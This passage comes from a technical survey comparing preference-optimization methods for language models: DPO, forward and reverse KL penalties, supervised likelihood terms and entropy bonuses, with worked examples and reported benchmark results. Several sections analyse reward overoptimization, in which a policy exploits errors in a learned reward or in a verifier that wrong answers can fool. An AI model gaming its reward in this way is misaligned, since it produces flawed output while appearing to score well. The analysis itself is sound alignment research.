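| Reverse KL method | 73.0% | 25.9 | 84.0% | 24.1 |

Each new method beats its counterpart, but mostly by one to three points, and with 600 summaries the sampling error alone is nearly two points. PMLE also stays much closer to π_ref than DPO, probably more because of its explicit penalty on fresh samples than because of the new preference model. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PMLE's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.2%, against 44.7% for DPO. The gap on Arena-Hard was only 1.4 points.

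None of the three methods minimizes forward KL directly. *Beyond RLHF* calls that intractable, because a reward model gives the target only up to its normalizing constant. Go and colleagues do estimate this constant, though for much shorter texts.

### Matching a target within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the normalizing constant by comparing only a few responses at a time. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group.

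1. Sample eight responses and give each a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature.
2. Compute the policy's shares by applying the same exponential formula to each response's average log-probability per token.
3. Add the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

(This DMPO is unrelated to the multi-turn method of Shi and colleagues. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes yet another method with the same name.)

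Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation to forward KL, but squared error pulls only weakly on a response whose share is close to zero, which is where forward KL pulls hardest. The target also doesn't include π_ref, and the experiments set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the reference.

Averaging over tokens changes the target even more. Li and colleagues state that a perfect match makes the policy sample responses in proportion to exp(r/T), but this proportionality holds only for the per-token average. For two 400-token responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, at T = 1, a perfect match would make the better one e^40 times as likely, not 1.1 times as their claim implies.

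The experiments used optimization problems, such as finding short routes, and an exact program checked and scored each answer. Solution quality relative to a standard solver, counting invalid answers as zero, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems shown as images. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, almost the same as GRPO, so the gain depends on combining the two. Li and colleagues leave learned rewards to future work.

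### When the target contains the reward's errors

Fitting a target more closely doesn't help if the target is wrong. In the three-response example, a policy that matches π_β exactly at β = 0.05 gives the bad response 69% of the probability, whichever divergence was used to fit it. With heavy-tailed errors of the kind Kwa and colleagues study, the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref can be infinite for every β, in which case π_β doesn't exist.

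The choice of divergence matters when the fit is imperfect, but neither direction is consistently safer. Suppose 1% of π_ref's answers are correct and another 0.5% are wrong but fool the verifier. Exploits then make up one-third of the filtered target. A close forward KL fit has to keep roughly that share. A reverse KL fit with limited capacity is less predictable, because it might drop either the exploits or the correct answers.

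The shape of the target can limit the effect of errors. A filtered target never raises any response's probability by more than a factor of 1/Z, so its chi-squared divergence from π_ref is 1/Z − 1. The chi-squared bound then limits the average error under the target to the root mean squared error under π_ref, divided by √Z. In the verifier example, Z is 1.5% and the bound is 0.58, while the actual average error is 0.33. An exponential target has no comparable limit that holds regardless of the size of the errors.

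This protection applies to the target, but a policy fitted by forward KL can still differ from it. If a policy puts 1% of its probability on responses to which the target gives zero probability, and otherwise matches the target perfectly, its forward KL is only 0.01 nats, however bad those responses are.

The experiments give little evidence about whether these methods lead models to exploit errors in the reward. Go, Kruszewski, Li and their colleagues mostly judged their models by the same classifier or checker that defined the target, so a model that exploited its mistakes would have scored well. *Beyond RLHF* used GPT-4 as a separate judge but reports results only for final models, so it doesn't show whether quality had begun to fall while the learned reward kept rising.

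## Adding a supervised likelihood term

DPO's loss depends only on how much probability the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both responses less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses that no labeler compared. A common remedy is to add a supervised term that penalizes low probability on preferred responses.

### When both probabilities fall

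Suppose π_ref assigns a probability of 30% to the preferred response to a prompt and 20% to the rejected one. The table compares π_ref with two policies that training might produce, at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss | −log π(y_w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.20 |
| A | 45% | 0.45% | 54.55% | 0.505 | 0.80 |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.505 | 2.30 |

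Policies A and B both make the preferred response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. But B gives the preferred response only a third of its original probability.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove an extreme version of this. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability freely. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. A policy that almost always gives responses that aren't in the data can therefore be optimal. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

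The probability of the preferred response also falls in very simple experiments. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Most of the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

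The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first coordinate stands for negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +3. Subtracting two similar answers cancels the meaning they share, so the step can favor an answer with the opposite meaning. (Training also adjusts the output vectors, which raises the preferred token directly, but not always by enough.)

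*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests another cause of the fall in preferred responses' likelihood. One training step on a single pair raised the likelihood of the preferred response, but also of responses with similar meanings. With many pairs, this effect on similar responses could lower the likelihood of preferred ones. The single-prompt runs of Razin and colleagues show that the fall can occur without other training examples, though they may make it worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses also fall on test data.

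DPO often improves general instruction following despite this displacement, so much of it is probably harmless. Safety training is a clear exception. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4%.

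### The combined loss

The usual remedy adds the negative log-likelihood of preferred responses, with a weight κ:

L = L_DPO − κ·E[log π(y_w|x)].

With κ = 1, the total loss in the table is 1.90 for π_ref, 1.30 for A and 2.81 for B, so policy B is now worse than leaving π_ref unchanged.

If the supervised responses are samples from π_ref, the added term is a forward KL penalty up to a constant:

−E_ref[log π(y|x)] = KL(π_ref‖π) + H(π_ref),

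where H(π_ref) is the reference's entropy, which training can't change.

Using only preferred responses changes the distribution that the policy imitates. If labelers compare two independent samples from π_ref, a response's probability of being the preferred one is

π_w(y|x) = 2·π_ref(y|x)·P(y beats a fresh sample from π_ref).

When pairs of responses are sampled from π_ref, the supervised likelihood term equals KL(π_w‖π) plus a constant, where π_w is the distribution of preferred responses. π_w favors better responses but gives each one at most twice its probability under π_ref. If the responses come from other models, the term instead pulls the policy toward those models' writing and no longer measures distance from π_ref.

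Both versions have the weakness of forward KL described in the previous section. They strongly penalize a collapse in the probability of good responses but barely penalize a small shift of probability to harmful ones.

Values of κ from different papers aren't directly comparable because some implementations divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. DPO initially raises the log-probability of the preferred response with weight β/2, which shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight stays at κ. At β = 0.1 and κ = 1, the likelihood term's weight is 20 times DPO's initial weight. Dividing by the length of a 200-token response reduces it to a tenth of DPO's initial weight.

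### A worst-case reward

The combined loss also follows from a form of pessimism. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy that does best when an imaginary adversary chooses the reward function:

max over π, min over r: η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L_BT(r).

Here L_BT(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the comparisons. The adversary chooses a reward function that gives the policy a low reward, but the loss penalizes it for contradicting the data. Where the data provide little information about a response, the adversary can assign it a low reward with almost no increase in the loss. The objective includes the baseline policy, π_base, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. The parameter η sets the weight on lowering the policy's reward relative to fitting the data.

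The reduction to a simple loss takes three steps.

1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds. This is valid only under a condition discussed below.
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed r, the best policy is the familiar π_r ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), and its penalized reward is β·log Z_r. What remains is to minimize η·E_base[β·log Z_r(x) − r(x, y)] + L_BT(r) over r.
3. Substitute r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z_r. The normalizing constant cancels, L_BT becomes the DPO loss, and the other term becomes −ηβ·E_base[log π_r(y|x)] plus a constant.

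The result is the combined loss with κ = ηβ. The usual version uses preferred responses as the baseline. Raising their likelihood leaves less probability for everything else, which lowers the implicit rewards of responses outside the data.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and whose reference probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%. The dataset is a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, however the remaining probability is split between the other two, so the third response can gain probability despite its reward of 0. Minimizing the combined loss puts all the probability on the first response.

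The example depends on a correct label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second response would win such a comparison 38% of the time. If it did, the combined loss would put all the probability on that response, and average true reward would fall from 0.675 to 0.5. Plain DPO could do no better in that case, but the likelihood term doesn't protect against bad labels, because it trains the model to imitate whichever response was labeled as preferred.

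### The guarantee and its tests

With η and β both proportional to 1/√n, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward against any comparator π* is at most of order

((1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√log(N_R/δ) + KL(π*‖π_ref))/√n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, true rewards lie between 0 and R, and N_R measures the size of the reward class. The coefficient C measures how far errors on the dataset's pairs can grow when the policy is the comparator and the alternative is the baseline. If the baseline and both responses in each pair come from π_ref, then C² is at most the C* of the χPO theorem.

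Like χPO's guarantee, this one is single-policy, but it doesn't require the data to come from π_ref. It does require that the true reward belong to the reward class, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and that the data cover both the comparator and the baseline.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model of similar size on a smaller preference dataset. They used held-out data to choose η = 0.005.

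| Benchmark | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, combined | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

The combined loss beat DPO in 56% of direct comparisons on held-out prompts for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 judged examples per model, the standard error is about four points, so neither result is clearly above chance. Also, η was tuned for the combined loss, while DPO used the same β, which was not tuned separately for DPO. A larger β might have produced some of the same improvement.

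### Two related proposals

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach nearly the same loss without swapping an order. They fit a reward function to the comparisons while penalizing reward functions under which the best policy would achieve a high value. They set the reward's arbitrary constant by requiring the reward to average zero under a chosen calibration policy, π_cal. Substituting the DPO formula for the reward turns the penalty into αβ·KL(π_cal‖π), where α is its weight. When developers can collect new comparisons, the method reverses the penalty's sign, which makes the policy explore by pushing it away from π_cal. The theory covers rewards that are linear in known features.

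Fisch and colleagues instead replace the preference labels. They train an explicit reward model, then fit the policy's implicit reward differences to the reward model's differences by squared error. Because these targets are finite, the loss does not push margins toward infinity, whereas DPO's loss does on a pair with a single label. A pessimistic version uses several plausible reward models and adds a KL term. Their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

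### The convexity condition

The swap in the first step of the derivation requires the reward class to be convex, or close to it. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues show that without this condition, the combined loss can fail no matter how the likelihood term is weighted.

The proof uses the four-response example that separated DPO from χPO, in which two reward functions swap the rewards of the two rare responses. When the data contain neither rare response, the likelihood term can't break the tie between the functions, because their policies differ only in which rare response they favor, and π_ref gives both responses the same probability. At least 6% of datasets contain neither rare response, however large n is, and the proof again assumes that training settles on the wrong function.

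Before the swap, the worst-case problem still has a good solution. A policy that favors either rare response does badly under one of the two reward functions, so the safe response is the better choice. After the swap, the adversary has to commit to one reward function first, so the policy can exploit that function.

The problem in the example goes away if the set of reward functions is convex, because the set then includes the average of the two functions. This average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the same as the safe response. With any positive weight on the likelihood term, it is the best choice among all mixtures of the two functions. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time and each rare response 8% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.03 for DPO with the wrong function.

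Neural networks fall between these cases. The average of two networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the class isn't convex, and Huang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. But a network twice as wide can compute the average exactly, and large models may approximate it closely. A class of two functions is also far more restrictive than the class any language model can represent. The proof therefore rules out the guarantee for general classes but leaves open whether the combined loss fails on real models.

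Even if the class were nearly convex, the theorem might not apply to the trained model, because it concerns the exact minimum of the loss and gradient descent may stop elsewhere. For language models, the adversarial derivation is best treated as a reason to try the term, but the evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

### Reasoning tasks

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They sampled many worked solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't. They trained on these pairs with the combined loss, then repeated the process with the new model. The table gives accuracy after one round.

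| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, correct solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, ARC-Challenge of science questions, and MATH of competition problems. On GSM8K, combining DPO with supervised training beat either one alone by a wide margin, and further rounds raised accuracy to 81.6%. On MATH, supervised training alone produced most of the gain, and DPO alone produced none.

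The DPO and likelihood terms each correct a fault in the other. On GSM8K, DPO alone lowered the log-probability of correct solutions. Supervised training alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, since the two share most of their style and vocabulary. Supervised training followed by DPO didn't work either, with an accuracy of 60.3% on GSM8K.

Pang and colleagues tried κ from 0.25 to 2 and used 1, dividing the log-likelihood by response length. They also tried β from 0.05 to 1 and used 0.1, but they report no separate search for plain DPO. A better β for DPO might narrow the 11-point gap on GSM8K.

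The result provides little evidence about overoptimization, because training used the known correct answers instead of a learned reward. The preferred responses were also mostly the model's own correct solutions, so the likelihood term amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues note that the term may be unnecessary when the responses come from other models.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with their Gemma model. The combined loss raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.3% to 49.9%. ARC-Challenge accuracy barely changed (50.0% with DPO and 49.8% with the combined loss), and the score on a Python programming test stayed at 54.2%.

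### Chat, refusals and published recipes

For open-ended chat, the effect depends on the setup. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported that adding the term to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score but helped on GSM8K. This is plausible because a correct solution is worth imitating, while the preferred chat response may only be the better of two mediocre ones. In the tests by Barla and colleagues described earlier, DPO with a likelihood term nearly matched χPO on Llama 3.1 but was ten points behind on Mistral.

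In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by discarding data instead. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, then ran plain DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. When the harm comes from pairs of nearly identical responses, removing those pairs may work better than adding a term to offset their effect.

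DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), puts the correction inside DPO's margin:

L = −E[log σ(β·(log u_w − log u_l − λ·max(0, −log u_w)))].

DPO-Positive's penalty applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than under π_ref. With λ = 5, policy B in the first table has a higher loss than π_ref. But reducing the rejected response's probability by another factor of about 240 would cancel the penalty completely, which may be why *Rethinking DPO* (2025) concludes that DPO-Positive shares DPO's problem. A separate likelihood term can't be canceled this way. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO-Positive was designed to address DPO's poor accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that their similarity score predicted which pairs make the preferred response less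 likely, but the number of edits didn't.

OpenAI added a likelihood term to InstructGPT's training to preserve general abilities, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which predates DPO, describes an objective that combines a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.02 with the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, at a coefficient of 27.8. Raising β as much as a hundredfold didn't fully reverse the declines and reduced reward substantially, while a large enough pretraining coefficient reversed them on two reading-comprehension tests.

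Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using DPO with β = 0.1 and a likelihood term for preferred responses, weighted by 0.2. Meta added the term to stabilize training, keep the desired formatting and stop those responses from losing probability. Two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 2 (2025), use a DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the response's length and has no likelihood term. For reasoning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining the DPO and likelihood losses, with equal weights in the open-source training library TRL.

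## Entropy bonuses and the diversity of outputs

A likelihood term keeps particular good responses probable, whereas an entropy bonus rewards variety of any kind. As noted earlier, the reverse KL penalty already contains an entropy term:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref).

Here H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y|x)] is its cross-entropy with the reference. Both averages are taken over the policy's responses. The cross-entropy is high when the policy writes text that is unlikely under π_ref. Ordinary RLHF gives both terms the weight β, so developers can't encourage more variety without also pulling the policy harder toward π_ref.

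### Separate weights

Suppose the entropy has weight τβ and the cross-entropy keeps weight β. The objective becomes

E[r] + τβ·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref),

which is the usual one when τ = 1. Taking out a factor of −τβ gives

−τβ·E[log π − log(π_ref^(1/τ)·exp(r/(τβ)))],

and the argument used for reverse KL then gives the unique optimum:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1/τ)·exp(r(x, y)/(τβ)) / Z(x).

This is the usual optimum π_β raised to the power 1/τ and rescaled, so τ acts as a temperature on whole responses. Solving for r and cancelling Z(x) leads to a DPO-style loss in which only the coefficient of the trained policy changes:

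L = −E[log σ(τβ·log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β·log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies this to disagreement between people. If 80% prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 4. When π_ref gives both answers the same probability, A is 4^(1/β) times as likely as B under the reverse KL optimum, or about a million times as likely at β = 0.1. The table adds a case in which π_ref gives A a probability of only 10%.

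| Entropy weight | Cross-entropy weight | A's probability, π_ref even | A's probability, π_ref gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Raising β to 1 also recovers the 80% split, but only if π_ref is balanced. With separate weights, the policy can stay close to the population's split even when π_ref favors the opposite side.

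Matching the split among raters isn't always desirable. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic HH, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, amplifying the majority preference removes noise, as a majority vote would.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). The obvious alternative is to train with DPO and raise the sampling temperature, which flattens each token's distribution separately. That can change which response is most likely, whereas τ preserves the order of responses by likelihood. Each token also adds another chance of an odd choice, so long responses deteriorate quickly.

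They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH with β = 0.1 and values of τ from 1 to 11. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality fell as τ rose, but most responses still made sense at τ = 11, while DPO's became unintelligible soon after the sampling temperature passed 1.5.

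Diversity also matters when a model gets many attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.5% on a hard problem lifts success over 128 attempts from 12% to 47%, while lowering p from 60% to 50% on an easy problem has almost no effect. Flattening the policy changes p in roughly this way, raising it on hard problems and lowering it on easy ones. In tests on 200 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH, plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL with 128 attempts beat DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

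SPL also improved calibration. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO left the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training. Moderately higher values of τ made it better calibrated than the starting model, with similar accuracy.

All these runs used β = 0.1, so they don't show how SPL compares with DPO at a larger β, which would also have produced more diverse outputs.

### Less entropy instead of more

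Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same loss but mostly recommend τ below 1, which makes the policy sharper than DPO would. They call their method H-DPO. They argue that developers usually sample at a temperature below 1 anyway, and that training for a sharp distribution is better than sharpening one afterwards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three seeds and measured diversity at a sampling temperature of 1.

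| τ | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.72 | 0.252 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.48 | 0.293 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 | 0.391 |

HumanEval tests programming, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests instruction following. Lowering τ slightly helped on every task, though the GSM8K gains are within the variation between seeds. Diversity fell steadily, as the theory predicts. But a sharper model still works at a higher sampling temperature, and at equal MMLU-Pro scores the models with smaller τ had higher entropy. Comparing models at one sampling temperature can therefore give the wrong ranking.

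With many attempts, the best τ depended on the task. On GSM8K, values below 1 did better overall. On HumanEval, they made little difference, and beyond 100 attempts τ = 1.1 did best. This is broadly compatible with the results for SPL, which had an advantage only on hard problems with many attempts.

### Preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) choose a target distribution first and derive the penalty from it. In this distribution, each response's probability is proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the reward model's predicted preferences. They look for a function R such that maximizing E[r + R(π(y|x))] gives this distribution.

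At an optimum, a small increase in any response's probability must bring the same benefit, so r + R(π) + π·R′(π) is the same for every response. The desired policy has r = log π + log Z. Substituting this gives

d(π·R(π))/dπ = constant − log π,

and the solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The penalty they need is therefore an entropy bonus with weight exactly 1 and no reference policy, the last row of the table for the 80% example.

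Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias toward π_ref. If all responses have equal rewards, moving away from π_ref doesn't increase the expected reward, so any such penalty leaves the policy at π_ref, with whatever preferences π_ref already has.

For language, the method had to be restricted to responses that resemble natural text. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, which would also be low for a policy that faithfully copied the reward model's errors.

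### Reward errors and nonsense

An entropy bonus doesn't depend on π_ref, so it doesn't protect against responses that are rare under π_ref and that the proxy overrates. In the earlier example with three responses, the overrated one had a reference probability of 2%. In the table, the entropy weight stays at 0.2 and only the cross-entropy weight is reduced.

| Entropy weight | Cross-entropy weight | Overrated response | Average true quality |
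|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 29% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 67% | 0.54 |

In this example, the protection comes from the cross-entropy.

An entropy bonus can also lead to nonsense, even when the proxy is accurate, because it rewards variety among meaningless strings as much as among meaningful ones, and there are vastly more meaningless strings. Suppose π_ref spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a million sensible responses and 0.1% evenly over 10¹² nonsensical ones, all with the same reward. The optimal policy gives nonsense 3% of the probability at τ = 1.2, 50% at τ = 1.5 and 97% at τ = 2. If the proxy scores nonsense one point lower, nonsense still gets 18% at τ = 2 and β = 0.1.

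SPL's models performed much better than this calculation suggests, probably because the loss uses only pairs from the dataset and training therefore never reaches the exact optimum on strings outside it.

A small bonus avoids these problems but adds little diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that entropy regularization alone amplifies reward differences just as a reverse KL penalty of the same weight does.

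### Kinds of diversity

A policy's entropy depends on how it spreads probability over strings, whether or not those strings express different ideas. A policy that goes from one phrasing of an opinion to a thousand equally likely phrasings gains 6.9 nats of entropy. Adding a second, equally likely opinion with as many phrasings adds only 0.7 nats. A policy can therefore get most of an entropy bonus by paraphrasing.

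| Kind of diversity | Common measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Entropy, self-BLEU, distinct-n | Paraphrases and gibberish both score well |
| Ideas | Distance between embeddings, ratings by a judge model | Results depend on the embedding or the judge |
| Opinions | Share of answers on each side, ability to take a requested side | Someone must define the sides |
| Solution methods | Success over many attempts, methods labeled by a model | Success also rises with skill |

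An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how much the texts differ in content. For their judge-based measures, Slocum and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate small groups of responses from 1 to 5. At the highest temperatures, the rating for varied content fell because the judge treated incoherent responses as similar.

Diversity measures can move in opposite directions for the same model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward. Under GRPO, the model's wording became more varied, with a distinct-n score rising from 0.413 to 0.497, but its content became more similar, with embedding diversity falling from 0.220 to 0.193.

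In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default opinions from its ability to take another side on request. They trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested them on held-out questions. With supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. With further training, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and mostly could no longer recognize which answer expressed that side.

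Their remedy is to specify how often each perspective should appear and maximize the usual KL-regularized reward under that constraint. The optimum changes the share of each perspective, but within each perspective it keeps the same distribution of responses as RLHF. Unlike an entropy bonus, this method can't reward the model for rewording one perspective instead of offering another.

### Does forward KL preserve diversity?

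In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Such training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it given many. They attribute this decline to reverse KL, which they say concentrates the model on a single kind of solution, and propose training the model to retain the solutions it could already produce.

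1. Before training, sample eight answers to each question from π_ref.
2. Set aside the questions that it nearly always gets right, together with a correct answer to each.
3. On the remaining questions, maximize reward with no penalty at all.
4. On the questions set aside, ignore the reward and minimize the divergence from π_ref, using the stored answers.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained to write database queries. Bird resembles the training data, and Spider contains different databases. The last column gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts.

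| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL, split data | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon, split data | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |
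| Jensen–Shannon, all data in both parts | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% | – |

Forward KL clearly preserved more of the model's abilities on unfamiliar tasks, but on Bird, forward and reverse KL were nearly equal with both one attempt and 16. In a second experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, the model's average accuracy over many attempts was 65.4% before training, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon.

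The comparison changes more than the divergence, because the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs also split the data, dropped the penalty on hard questions and rehearsed only correct answers. Changing only the split, so that both parts used all the questions, raised Jensen–Shannon's accuracy over 16 attempts on Bird by 4.2 points, far more than the gap between forward and reverse KL. A fair test would apply reverse KL to the same split.

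These experiments also concern diversity and forgetting, not overoptimization. A program checks the answers, so there is no learned reward for the model to exploit. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that forward KL would keep a chatbot from exploiting a reward model, and the earlier examples suggest that it would be less effective than reverse KL at preventing this.

### Collapse under either direction

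GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the KL matters less than the reward gaps, the reference probabilities and β. In the published abstract (ICLR 2026), they describe the regularizer as one of several things that determine the target. Under either penalty, correct answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, the reverse KL optimum makes the two equally likely at

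β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log π_ref).

In one example, one output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so the preference between them flips at β = 0.13.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer either 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer across several values of β. That answer was usually 1, which the original model already favored. Unless the original model almost always answered 1, the optimal policy would be less collapsed than this, so the training dynamics must contribute.

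Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses above a chosen threshold. It picks the likeliest of them under π_ref, z, and gives each other one the reward

r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

With MARA under reverse KL, the reference probability cancels from the optimum, so all high-scoring responses become equally likely. In the experiment with two answers, MARA produced more diverse outputs than ordinary training at similar accuracy, with either direction of KL. On the chat task, a second reward model gave MARA scores of 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1.

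Cancelling π_ref is dangerous when the reward is unreliable. In the three-response example, a threshold of 0.5 admits both the good response and the overrated one. At β = 0.1, MARA gives each a probability of 47%, whereas the ordinary reverse KL optimum gives the overrated response 21%.

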